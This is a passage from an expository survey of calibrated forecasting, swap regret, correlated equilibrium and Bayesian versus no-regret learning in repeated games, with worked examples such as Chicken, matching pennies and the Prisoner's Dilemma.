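Narrowing the range of forecasts over which users hesitate, here 0.6 to 0.8, reduces the loss from hesitating but magnifies the effect of errors in the forecasts. The best compromise has a total regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 for a million days. Hartline and colleagues reach the same order by adding noise to the forecasts, so that users can keep their sharp thresholds. Their method turns an average distance to calibration of $\varepsilon$ into a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ a day, and they prove that no method of adjusting the forecasts without seeing the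 weather can do better in general. Users with sharp thresholds do much better with forecasts designed directly for low swap regret, like Hu and Wu's.

Foster and Hart argue that users lose little by responding smoothly to forecasts, since near the threshold it hardly matters which action they take. Acting at random there also shows them how much they would have lost by taking the other action, and it lets the forecaster be deterministic, as in defensive forecasting.

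Rounding forecasts before acting on them also makes it possible to check a forecaster from a finite record. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Without rounding, each forecast occurs only once in any finite record, so someone with hindsight can replace it with the actual outcome. The record's Calibration Decision Loss is therefore at least 1/9, however long the record is.

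Bairaktari and colleagues therefore have users round each forecast to a grid, choosing at random between the two nearest points, then best-respond to the rounded number. They construct a measure that bounds the swap regret of every such user, up to a factor of 4. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this measure is only of order $\log T/\sqrt T$ over $T$ days. An older approach, which sorts the forecasts into bins and adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes, gives $T^{-1/3}$.

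### Users with other information

A forecaster who always says 0.5 in the town where it rains on odd days is calibrated, but a forecaster who uses the date can do better. Parikshit Gopalan and co-authors introduced omniprediction, which addresses this by comparing the forecaster with a stated list of competitors. An omnipredictor is a single forecaster that every agent in a stated class can trust and do about as well as by trusting any competitor on the list. The list might contain every forecasting rule that uses the date in a simple way.

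Both earlier guarantees fit this pattern. The result is U-calibration if the competitors are the constant forecasts, and low swap regret if they are all functions of the forecaster's own predictions, such as "predict 0.2 whenever the forecaster predicts 0.4".

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, combine omniprediction and swap regret into one definition, decision swap regret, and give algorithms that achieve it against an adversary even when outcomes are vectors and losses are not linear in them. *Panprediction* extends the idea to users with different tasks as well as different losses, and reduces the problem to a form of calibration.

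Users may also need a forecast of something other than a probability, such as a median. In *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) treat an agent who picks a number between 0 and 1 and then faces a convex loss of limited slope. They reduce the agent's swap regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to nearly $\sqrt T$, and their method also gives calibrated forecasts of many quantities like the median.

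### One probability for every purpose

A coherent agent uses the same probability of rain to price a ticket, pack an umbrella or plan a harvest. In the long run, calibrated forecasts serve many people in the same way, even if they share nothing but the forecast. The beliefs behind a learner with no swap regret explain only that learner's choices, whereas a calibrated forecaster's announced probabilities are beliefs that justify the choices of every agent who trusts them. A middleman who replaces any one agent's actions by a fixed rule gains nothing on average, whatever that agent's payoffs.

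Under U-calibration, the middleman can still profit from an agent with three or more actions, as in the umbrella and coat example. Either way, the forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs.

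## Correlated equilibrium as the coherence of a group

When several agents play against one another, an outsider who bets against all of them at once may be able to profit from the group even if each player's choice makes sense on its own. The condition that prevents this is correlated equilibrium, which game theorists had already arrived at by asking when players would follow advice from a common source.

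### Advice worth following

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or to dare. Each cell gives the row driver's payoff and then the column driver's:

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual daring, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part.

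- A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "swerve". Daring pays 7 and swerving would pay 6.
- A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare. Swerving pays 4 on average and daring would pay 3.5.

Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. In general, a joint distribution z over outcomes is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions j and k,

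$$\sum_{s:\,s_i=j} z(s)\,\big[u_i(k,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big]\le 0,$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions in outcome s. The left-hand side is what player i would gain by playing k whenever the advice is j.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are statistically independent. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver dares and the other swerves, and in the third each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. The drivers' expected payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in each equilibrium, so no lottery over the three could give both drivers 5.

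Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, shows that correlated equilibrium does not require a mediator. If the players share the same prior distribution over everything that might happen, including one another's choices, and each maximises expected payoff given some private information, then the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium.

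### Bets against the group

Nau and McCardle objected to starting from a shared prior, because nobody can observe it. They started instead from the bets that players' choices imply. A player who chooses action j over action k shows that they would accept a bet that pays j's payoff minus k's whenever they play j. Before the game, an outside observer may place any non-negative stake on each of these bets with every player. An outcome is jointly coherent if no set of stakes wins the observer money when that outcome occurs and never loses money in any other.

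The next game, which they take from the economist Douglas Bernheim, shows how a group can be incoherent when no single player is:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row would play Top if they expected Column to play Right. Column would play Right if they expected Bottom, Row would play Bottom if they expected Left, and Column would play Left if they expected Top. Each of the four choices is a best reply to some belief, but together they require each player to outguess the other.

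The observer stakes one unit on every bet attached to these four actions. If the outcome is Top and Left, Row earned 0 but would have earned 5 from Middle and 7 from Bottom, so the observer wins 12 from Row. Column earned 7 and would have earned 5 or 0 from the other two actions, so she loses 9 to Column. Her profit is 3, as it is at the other three corners. She wins 1 if exactly one player picks a middle action and breaks even if both do. Middle and Centre is therefore the only jointly coherent outcome, and it is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

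Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. To prove the "if" direction, suppose a correlated equilibrium gives outcome d positive probability. By the defining inequality, each bet has an expected value of at least zero for the player who accepts it, so any combination of the bets has an expected value of at least zero for the players together. If the observer could win at d without losing at any other outcome, the players' combined expected value would be negative, which is a contradiction.

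The other direction uses the same duality argument as de Finetti's theorem. Write the players' combined payoffs from the bets as a list with one number per outcome. The lists that the observer can produce with non-negative stakes form a cone. By a version of Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, exactly one of two things is true:

- The cone contains a list that is negative at d and nowhere positive, which is a riskless profit for the observer.
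- A probability distribution exists that gives d positive weight and gives every bet a non-negative expected value for the player.

The distribution in the second case is a correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid riskless losses as a group therefore choose as if they shared a prior, even if none of them has one.

Some outcome is always jointly coherent. If none were, the observer could add up her stakes against each outcome and win whatever happened. But players who knew her stakes could each randomise with probabilities p that solve p = pQ, the equation in Blum and Mansour's algorithm, where the entries of Q are her stakes on replacing one action by another. Each player then gives up every action's payoff as often as they receive it, so the expected transfer is zero whatever the others do, and she can't be sure of winning. Every finite game therefore has a correlated equilibrium, and the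 proof doesn't need the fixed-point theorem that Nash used to prove his equilibrium exists.

### The observer's winnings are swap regret

In Chicken all four outcomes are jointly coherent, including mutual daring, which has probability 1/9 in the third Nash equilibrium. The observer's winnings from staking one unit with each driver are:

| Outcome | Bets on swerving instead of daring | Bets on daring instead of swerving |
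|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 | +2 |
| One dares | −1 | −2 |
| Both dare | +4 | 0 |

Every stake loses money in some outcome where exactly one driver dares, so an observer has no Dutch book against the drivers. But if both drivers dare in every round, an observer who notices this and takes the first set of bets wins 4 a round. Like the forecaster who always said 0.90, the drivers lose steadily to anyone who learns from the record.

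These bets correspond to the deviations used to define swap regret. If the observer picks one replacement for each action and stakes one unit on it, she wins from each player exactly what that player would have gained by making the same replacements, which is at most the player's swap regret. Her average winnings per round are therefore at most the sum of the players' average swap regrets. For example, two drivers who each have an average swap regret of 0.01 together lose at most 0.02 per round.

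Low swap regret also keeps the record of play close to equilibrium. Let $z_T(s)$ be the fraction of the first T rounds that ended in outcome s. A player's average gain from replacing j by k is then

$$\sum_{s:\,s_i=j} z_T(s)\,\big[u_i(k,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big],$$

which is the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition with the record of play in place of z. If no player's average swap regret exceeds ε, the record violates each condition by at most ε.

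*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) uses this to prove that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if these average gains all vanish. Suppose they vanish but the record is at least some fixed distance from the set infinitely often. Those records are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges. Its limit satisfies every condition with ε = 0 and is therefore a correlated equilibrium, but it must also be at least that fixed distance from the set, which is a contradiction.

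An observer can sometimes detect incoherence without the joint record. *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026) considers an observer who knows only how often each player chose each action. In one example, two players earn 9 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Row chooses the two options equally often, while Column chooses the second in three quarters of the rounds.

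Choosing the second option is sensible for Column only if Row also chooses it on at least nine tenths of the rounds when Column does. Row would then have to choose it on at least 67.5 per cent of all rounds, but does so on only 50 per cent. The observer advises Column to switch to the first option whenever Column would have played the second, and charges 9 each time. She also pays Row 10 whenever Row plays the second. The players as a group never lose by this arrangement, and she expects to make 9 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.5 = 1.75 a round. Chambers and co-authors prove that, in general, the players' separate frequencies fit some correlated equilibrium exactly when no scheme of this kind has a positive expected profit.

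### Learning procedures that lead there

If every player in a group uses an algorithm with no swap regret, such as Blum and Mansour's, the empirical distribution of their play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. None of them needs to know the others' payoffs or intend to reach an equilibrium.

Foster and Vohra (1997) proved the first result of this kind in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's next move and plays a best reply to them. Best replies to calibrated forecasts leave no swap regret, so the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

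The players must also break ties consistently. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose that in every round each forecasts a 50 per cent chance that the other will play heads, which makes heads and tails equally good replies, and that both play tails on odd rounds and heads on even ones. Both forecasts are calibrated and every move is a best reply, but the coins always match. The loser would gain 2 a round by swapping heads and tails. Foster and Vohra therefore require each player to always reply to a given forecast in the same way.

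Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure needs no forecasts. It is a form of regret matching that works with pairs of actions. In every round, each player does the following:

1. Take the action j from the previous round.
2. For every other action k, calculate the average gain per round from having played k every time the player chose j. Treat negative gains as zero.
3. Switch to k with probability equal to that gain divided by a large constant μ. Otherwise, play j again.

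Suppose that after ten rounds of Chicken, both drivers have dared in four rounds and Row alone has dared in three, including the latest. Swerving in those seven rounds would have raised Row's total payoff by 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5, or 0.5 per round averaged over all ten. With μ = 20, Row swerves in the next round with probability 0.025 and dares again with probability 0.975.

If every player follows this rule, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The tendency to repeat the last action is essential. Without it, two people who want to choose the same café but start at different ones would trade places forever, because each would always switch when the other café looked better.

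An opponent who knows the rule can keep the player's regret positive. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works against any opponent, by Blackwell's theorem. In every round the player solves p = pQ, with the current regrets as the entries of Q, and the expected average regret after t rounds is of order $1/\sqrt t$.

### Faster learning when everyone learns

The $1/\sqrt t$ rate holds even against opponents who try to cause regret. Players who all use the same kind of learning algorithm are more predictable, and *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) uses this predictability to get a faster rate. When everyone uses its algorithm, each player's total swap regret is kept to order $\log T$, so the record, computed from the players' probabilities, approaches the set of correlated equilibria at a rate of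 $\log T/T$. Against an adversary, the algorithm still keeps total swap regret to order $\sqrt T$.

The algorithm places an "optimistic" learner, which expects the next payoffs to resemble the last ones, inside Blum and Mansour's reduction. The proof has three steps:

- Each player's swap regret is at most a term of order log T, plus a term that grows with changes in the payoffs from round to round, minus a term that grows with changes in the player's own probabilities.
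- Payoffs change only because other players' probabilities change. Summed over all players, the subtracted terms outweigh the added ones, so total swap regret is at most order log T minus a multiple of total movement.
- Swap regret is never negative, because keeping every action is itself a swap rule. Total movement is therefore at most of order log T, so payoffs hardly change and each player's own regret is also of order log T.

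The last step would fail for external regret, which can be negative.

The improvement takes longer to appear in larger games. With n players and m actions each, the new bound is of order $nm^{5/2}\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{m\log m\;T}$ for the adversarial guarantee. Ignoring constants, the bounds for two players with two actions each are about 156 and 1,180 after a million rounds. With ten actions each, they are about 8,700 and 4,800, and the new bound becomes smaller only after about four million rounds.

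### What external regret leaves open

Players with no external regret reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player gains by committing to one action in advance instead of following the recommended actions. This condition is the same as correlated equilibrium when each player has two actions, as in Chicken, but can be much weaker when players have more.

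Suppose two players each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match. Each can also press a button that adds 0.1 to their own payoff whatever the other does, so not pressing it is always a mistake. If they alternate in step between left and right and never press the button, each earns 1 a round. The best fixed action, such as always playing left and pressing the button, would have earned 0.6 a round on average. Neither player has any external regret, yet every action they play is strictly dominated. An observer who bets on pressing the button wins 0.2 a round from the pair without any risk.

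Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, note that a coarse correlated equilibrium may put weight only on strictly dominated actions, so convergence to this set can be of little help in predicting what players will do. They also show that a large class of algorithms, including regret matching for external regret, nearly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In some two-player games, such as those solvable by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions, these algorithms lead to Nash equilibrium.

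### What the players may never reach

When players have no swap regret, the record of their play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, but their current behaviour need not converge. If two drivers cycle forever through both swerving, only Column daring and only Row daring, their record approaches the one-third equilibrium, but their behaviour never settles. The record may also keep drifting along the set instead of approaching a single equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues note that in some games the play of any no-regret algorithm fails to converge.

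The guarantee also does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. In Chicken, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff gives probability 0.5 to both drivers swerving and 0.25 to each outcome in which only one dares, and each driver earns 5.25. The one with the lowest total payoff gives probability 0.4 to each outcome in which only one dares and 0.2 to both daring, and each driver earns 3.6. An observer can't profit from either equilibrium. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, players with suitable calibrated forecasts can reach any correlated equilibrium, so calibration alone does not rule any of them out.

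Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, call this the "selection gap" and try to close it for agents that learn with neural networks. During training, a central network receives all the agents' actions and estimates how much each agent would gain by switching. The agents maximise their total payoff subject to a limit on these estimated regrets, and the penalty on an agent rises while its regret is above the limit. Lee and colleagues report high collective payoffs in small matrix games and simulated environments. Because the regrets are estimates, the theorems above don't guarantee that the result is close to an equilibrium. The agents also have to train together towards a shared objective.

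Nash equilibrium is harder to reach. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies players who continuously adjust their probabilities. The adjustment is uncoupled if each player's rule can depend on everyone's current probabilities and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one Nash equilibrium.

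One proof uses a three-player game in which each player has two actions and wants to mismatch the next player. The only Nash equilibrium is for every player to choose each action with probability 1/2.

- Suppose player 1 moves to 51–49 while the others stay at 50–50. A slight change in player 3's payoffs would make this the equilibrium, and a convergent rule would then have to leave player 1 there.
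- Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stand still in the original game.
- The same holds for the other two players, so nobody corrects their own small deviations from 50–50.
- Near the equilibrium, the volume of a small cloud of starting points changes at a rate equal to the sum of these self-corrections. That sum is zero, so the cloud can't shrink to a point at the rate that stable convergence requires.

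Uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players adjust. Learners who react to the same history come to act in correlated ways, whereas Nash equilibrium requires players to act independently.

The impossibility result has exceptions. Uncoupled rules converge to Nash equilibrium in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. Players can also find an equilibrium by experimenting at random. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, uncoupled players who remember only the last two rounds can reach such an equilibrium with probability 1.

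## Bayesian learners and adaptive learners in repeated games

The players in the last section adjusted to past payoffs and needed no theory of how their opponents choose. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the strategies its opponents might follow, where a strategy is a rule that gives a choice, or probabilities over choices, after every possible history of play. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule after each round and plays whatever maximises its expected payoff over the rest of the game. If the priors are right in one respect, such players approach Nash equilibrium.

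### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, so earning 3 every round forever is worth 30 and earning 1 every round forever is worth 10.

Each player believes that the other plays "grim trigger" with probability q and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

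- Cooperating in the first round is worth 30 against grim trigger, because cooperation can then continue. Against "always defect" it is worth 0 + 9 = 9, because the player switches to defecting in the second round.
- Defecting from the start is worth 5 + 9 = 14 against grim trigger and 10 against "always defect".

Cooperating is better when 30q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q), that is, when q is above 1/17, or about 0.06.

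If both players start with q = 0.1, both cooperate, each becomes certain that the other plays grim trigger, and they cooperate forever. If both start with q = 0.05, both defect, and each becomes certain that the other always defects. If one starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.05, the first cooperates once and both defect from the second round on. In all three cases the players predict each other perfectly after one round, and their play from then on is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The priors determine whether that equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 30 or 10.

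The example works because the best reply to such a prior is always one of the two strategies in it. A player with q above 1/17 in effect plays grim trigger, and one with q below 1/17 always defects. Each prior therefore gives positive weight to what the other player actually does, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

### Merging of opinions

A grain of truth limits how long a Bayesian can keep making bad forecasts. If the player's prior gives positive weight w to the opponent's true strategy, the player assigns every history a probability at least w times its true probability.

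A Skeptic who knows the true strategy can bet against the player's forecasts so that each round multiplies its capital by the true probability of the observed move divided by the forecast probability. After any history, its capital has been multiplied by the true probability of the whole history divided by the probability the player gave it, which is at most 1/w. If w is 0.001, Skeptic can never multiply its money by more than 1,000, however long the game lasts.

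With two actions, the logarithm of Skeptic's capital grows in each round by an expected amount of at least 2(r − p)², where r is the true probability and p the forecast. The expected total of these amounts is at most ln(1/w), so

$$E\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(r_t-p_t)^2\le \tfrac12\ln\frac1w .$$

For w = 0.001 the right-hand side is about 3.5, so the player can expect its forecast to be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds of the infinite game.

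David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. It requires only absolute continuity, meaning that the player gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. The player's forecasts of the entire future, not just the next round, then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The proof tracks the ratio between the player's probability for the history so far and the true one. This ratio almost surely converges to a positive number. As it does, further events change it less and less, so the player's probabilities for those events must be close to the true ones.

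### From accurate forecasts to Nash equilibrium

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies this to games. If every player's prior satisfies the condition and every player best-responds to their beliefs, each eventually best-responds to nearly correct forecasts of the others' play. From some round on, play is therefore close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

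The forecasts become accurate only for what actually happens. Suppose the player with q = 0.05 meets an opponent who plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The player defects, sees one cooperation and then only defections, and correctly predicts defection forever. It believes it has triggered a grim opponent. It never finds out that a single cooperative move would have restored cooperation, which from the third round on was worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with the 10 it gets from defecting. The theorem still holds because two players who always defect would produce the same play from the second round on, and they are in equilibrium.

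Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also leaves a very wide range of outcomes. *Belief Learning*, a survey entry for the Palgrave dictionary of economics, notes that repeated games with patient players have a very large set of equilibria. It reconciles the theorem with Hart and Mas-Colell's result that uncoupled players cannot reach Nash equilibrium in all games. If best-responding players form forecasts without regard to each other's payoffs, they cannot learn to predict each other in every game, so a prior with a grain of truth must already reflect the opponent's payoffs.

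### Why broad priors exclude best replies

A natural way to get a grain of truth is to start with a very broad prior. Consider matching pennies again, where player A wins when the coins match. A believes that B tosses the same biased coin in every round and considers every bias equally likely. After seeing r heads in n rounds, A forecasts heads with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) and plays the more likely side, or heads in a tie.

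B alternates, starting with tails. A's forecasts of heads are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, so A plays heads, tails, heads, tails, and loses every round. A never learns this simple pattern because its prior includes only coins with a fixed bias, and it becomes ever more confident that B is tossing a fair coin.

When two such players meet, each is wrongly certain that the other tosses a coin, while both follow a definite rule that depends on the history of play. Nachbar (2003), in a discussion-paper version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one.

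Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem is general, and the published version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) extended the result to players who randomise and who only approximately optimise. Imagine that each player has a list of strategies the other might use. In a large class of games, no priors allow the lists to meet three conditions together:

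- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies on the lists, both come to predict the course of play.
- **Diversity.** If a strategy is on a list, simple variations are too. These include a copy with its choices relabelled and, for a strategy that randomises, some deterministic version of it.
- **Consistency.** Each player's best reply to its own prior, or something close to it, is on the other player's list.

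The proof is short for matching pennies. Suppose A's best reply is a deterministic strategy s on B's list. By diversity, A's list contains a strategy for B that predicts s and plays the opposite, which Nachbar calls the "evil twin" of s. If B played it, A would learn to predict it and would then expect to lose every round by playing s. But A can always expect to break even by tossing a fair coin, so s was not a best reply.

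Even a prior that covers a very large set of opponent strategies can leave out the opponent's best reply. If each player expects the other to remember only the last k rounds, the best reply requires remembering more than k rounds. If each player's prior includes every strategy a computer could carry out, no computer can carry out the best reply. As in Dawid's results on forecasting, this happens because a Bayesian's own forecasting rule is more complicated than anything in its prior.

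The theorem holds for any degree of patience in games like matching pennies, where an opponent who sees a player's choice in advance can hold that player's payoff below what the player could guarantee by randomising. For impatient players, it extends to every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single round.

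*Belief Learning* adds that Nachbar's theorem is about which priors a player could sensibly hold and does not rule out convergence. Variants of the coin-tossing model converge in many games even though their priors are inconsistent in his sense.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion without any restriction on the priors. In their version of matching pennies, the players win different prizes for different outcomes, such as an ice cream cone for matching on heads and a milkshake for matching on tails. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

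Suppose first that the players care only about the current round, and that A predicts tails and therefore plays tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For given tastes, B is indifferent at one exact probability of A playing heads, say 0.41372…. B's forecast can depend only on the history and B's initial beliefs, and ten rounds have about a million possible histories. Even over an infinite game, the possible forecasts form a countable list. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that B's point of indifference is on that list is zero. Therefore, in every round at least one player makes a bad prediction.

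Players who care about the future could cooperate on a predictable pattern, so Foster and Young need a longer argument. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and add small random amounts to the payoffs.

- Each player can secure about zero per round by tossing a fair coin. If both predict well for a long stretch, their expected payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more than that.
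- A player who strongly favoured one action would give the opponent a clear gain, so both must randomise throughout the stretch.
- A player who randomises for m rounds in a row is indifferent between m heads and m tails. For large m, this holds only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

With probability 1, some player never learns to predict, meaning that its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to Nash equilibrium.

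An outside observer may notice nothing wrong, because in matching pennies the long-run frequencies of play under the coin-tossing model approach 50–50, as in equilibrium. The result also depends on the continuous range of tastes. According to *Belief Learning*, if the true pair of tastes had positive probability from the start, players who learn to predict play would eventually randomise as the equilibrium requires.

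Foster and Young later dropped the assumption of exact rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents, tests it against the opponents' recent moves and adopts a new one when it fails. The players' strategies are always close to best replies to their current hypotheses, and are close to an equilibrium most of the time. But players who replace a failed hypothesis abandon their prior, so they are not coherent over time as a Bayesian is.

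### Two ways to recover a grain of truth

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirements for learning are too strong. Suppose two players each earn 2 if A plays heads and B plays tails, 1 if A plays tails and B plays heads, and nothing if they choose the same side. If A always plays heads, the evil twin of that strategy is for B to always play heads too, so both earn nothing forever. A rational B would never play that strategy, so A doesn't need a prior that lets it learn it.

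Norman therefore requires only that players learn to predict the play that results from their own optimising. Together with consistency, this is enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players can meet this requirement in many coordination games. For example, if they know that the other's memory is at most some large number of rounds, they can start from a uniform prior over all strategies with that memory limit and learn to coordinate. Matching pennies remains a problem, because the evil twin in that game is an opponent playing well. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses Norman's condition and a grain of truth to analyse language models as Bayesian players.

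The other approach is to find a class of strategies that contains its own best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers correctly when there is a clear answer and may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

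The oracle's random answers prevent paradox. For example, a program can query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. A forecaster can use randomisation in the same way against an adversary that makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5.

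Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider the class of all environments that a program with such an oracle can simulate. They prove that a program with the oracle can also carry out the Bayes-optimal policy for a suitable prior over this class. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian players of equal power, and each player has a grain of truth about the others. This is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because the class fails one of his conditions, that it contain a deterministic version of every strategy that randomises. An evil twin can run its victim's program, but in borderline cases the oracle answers each of them at random, so the twin cannot copy the victim's answers.

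No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) relies on some of them being limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. Players in the paper's class end up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They must all share the same oracle, an assumption the paper concedes is hard to justify. Sharing an oracle is itself a kind of coordination, which the priors were supposed to make unnecessary.

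### The two kinds of learner compared

| | Bayesian best-responder | No-regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the others | The prior gives positive weight to what they do | None |
| Guarantee | Highest expected payoff, counting the others' reactions | Average payoff close to the best rule in the comparator class, holding the others' moves fixed |
| Where it holds | In the learner's own expectation, and in fact if the prior is right | On every sequence, up to the learner's own random draws |
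| Where a group of them ends up | Near a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game | Near the correlated equilibria of the single round, if swap regret vanishes |
| Coherence | At every step | Only in the long-run average |
| Computing cost | Planning grows exponentially with the look-ahead, and the broadest priors are uncomputable | A running total for each action, or for each pair of actions |

A Bayesian learner has the advantage that it can plan. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the opponent's moves held fixed, defecting always gives a payoff at least 1 higher than cooperating. A learner with an external regret of R has therefore cooperated in at most R rounds, so a no-regret learner almost never cooperates. Against grim trigger it averages about 1 a round, while a Bayesian who initially assigned grim trigger a probability of 0.1 gets 3.

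Planning also takes a lot of computation. When two players have two actions each, a round has four possible outcomes. At a discount of 0.9, a player has to look 22 rounds ahead to cover nine tenths of the total weight, and there are about $10^{13}$ histories of that length. A prior with a simple structure avoids most of this computation, as in the grim trigger example.

The Bayesian can also do much worse. Against the alternating opponent in matching pennies, A loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds while expecting to break even or better in each round. Always playing heads would have broken even. Exponential weights has an expected loss of at most about 333 against any opponent, and it requires no assumption about how the opponent chooses.

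A's forecasts have a guarantee on every sequence, but only against the hypotheses in A's prior. A Skeptic who bet on the fair coin, the best coin in hindsight, against A's forecasts would have multiplied its capital by only about 80 in 10,000 rounds, while one who bet that the outcomes would alternate would have at least doubled it every round.

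## Bounded inductive rationality

A Bayesian player has to work out everything that follows from its prior, which is usually beyond an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent may also learn only the reward of the option it takes, so always taking the option with the highest expected reward can go wrong. If the agent expects a reward of 0.1 from one option and 0.5 from another, and the second always gives 0.5 as expected, it never takes the first and never discovers that the first gives 0.9.

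*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for the choices of such an agent. The agent has to test hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The paper calls an agent that meets the standard a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

### Choosing without knowing everything

In each round the agent chooses from a finite list of options, states the reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. The environment may react to the agent's choices, even by changing the options in later rounds, but the agent aims only for the highest reward in the current round.

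Suppose one option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π and the other pays 0.6. Bayesian decision theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it recommends only that the agent take the first option if the digit is 1 and the second if it is 0. Calculating the digit is probably infeasible, and an agent that can't predict it better than chance should clearly take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why.

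### The two requirements

Let $e_t$ be the agent's estimate in round t and $r_t$ its reward. The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run, so for every ε > 0 there must be a round after which

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le\varepsilon$$

always holds. Underestimating is allowed.

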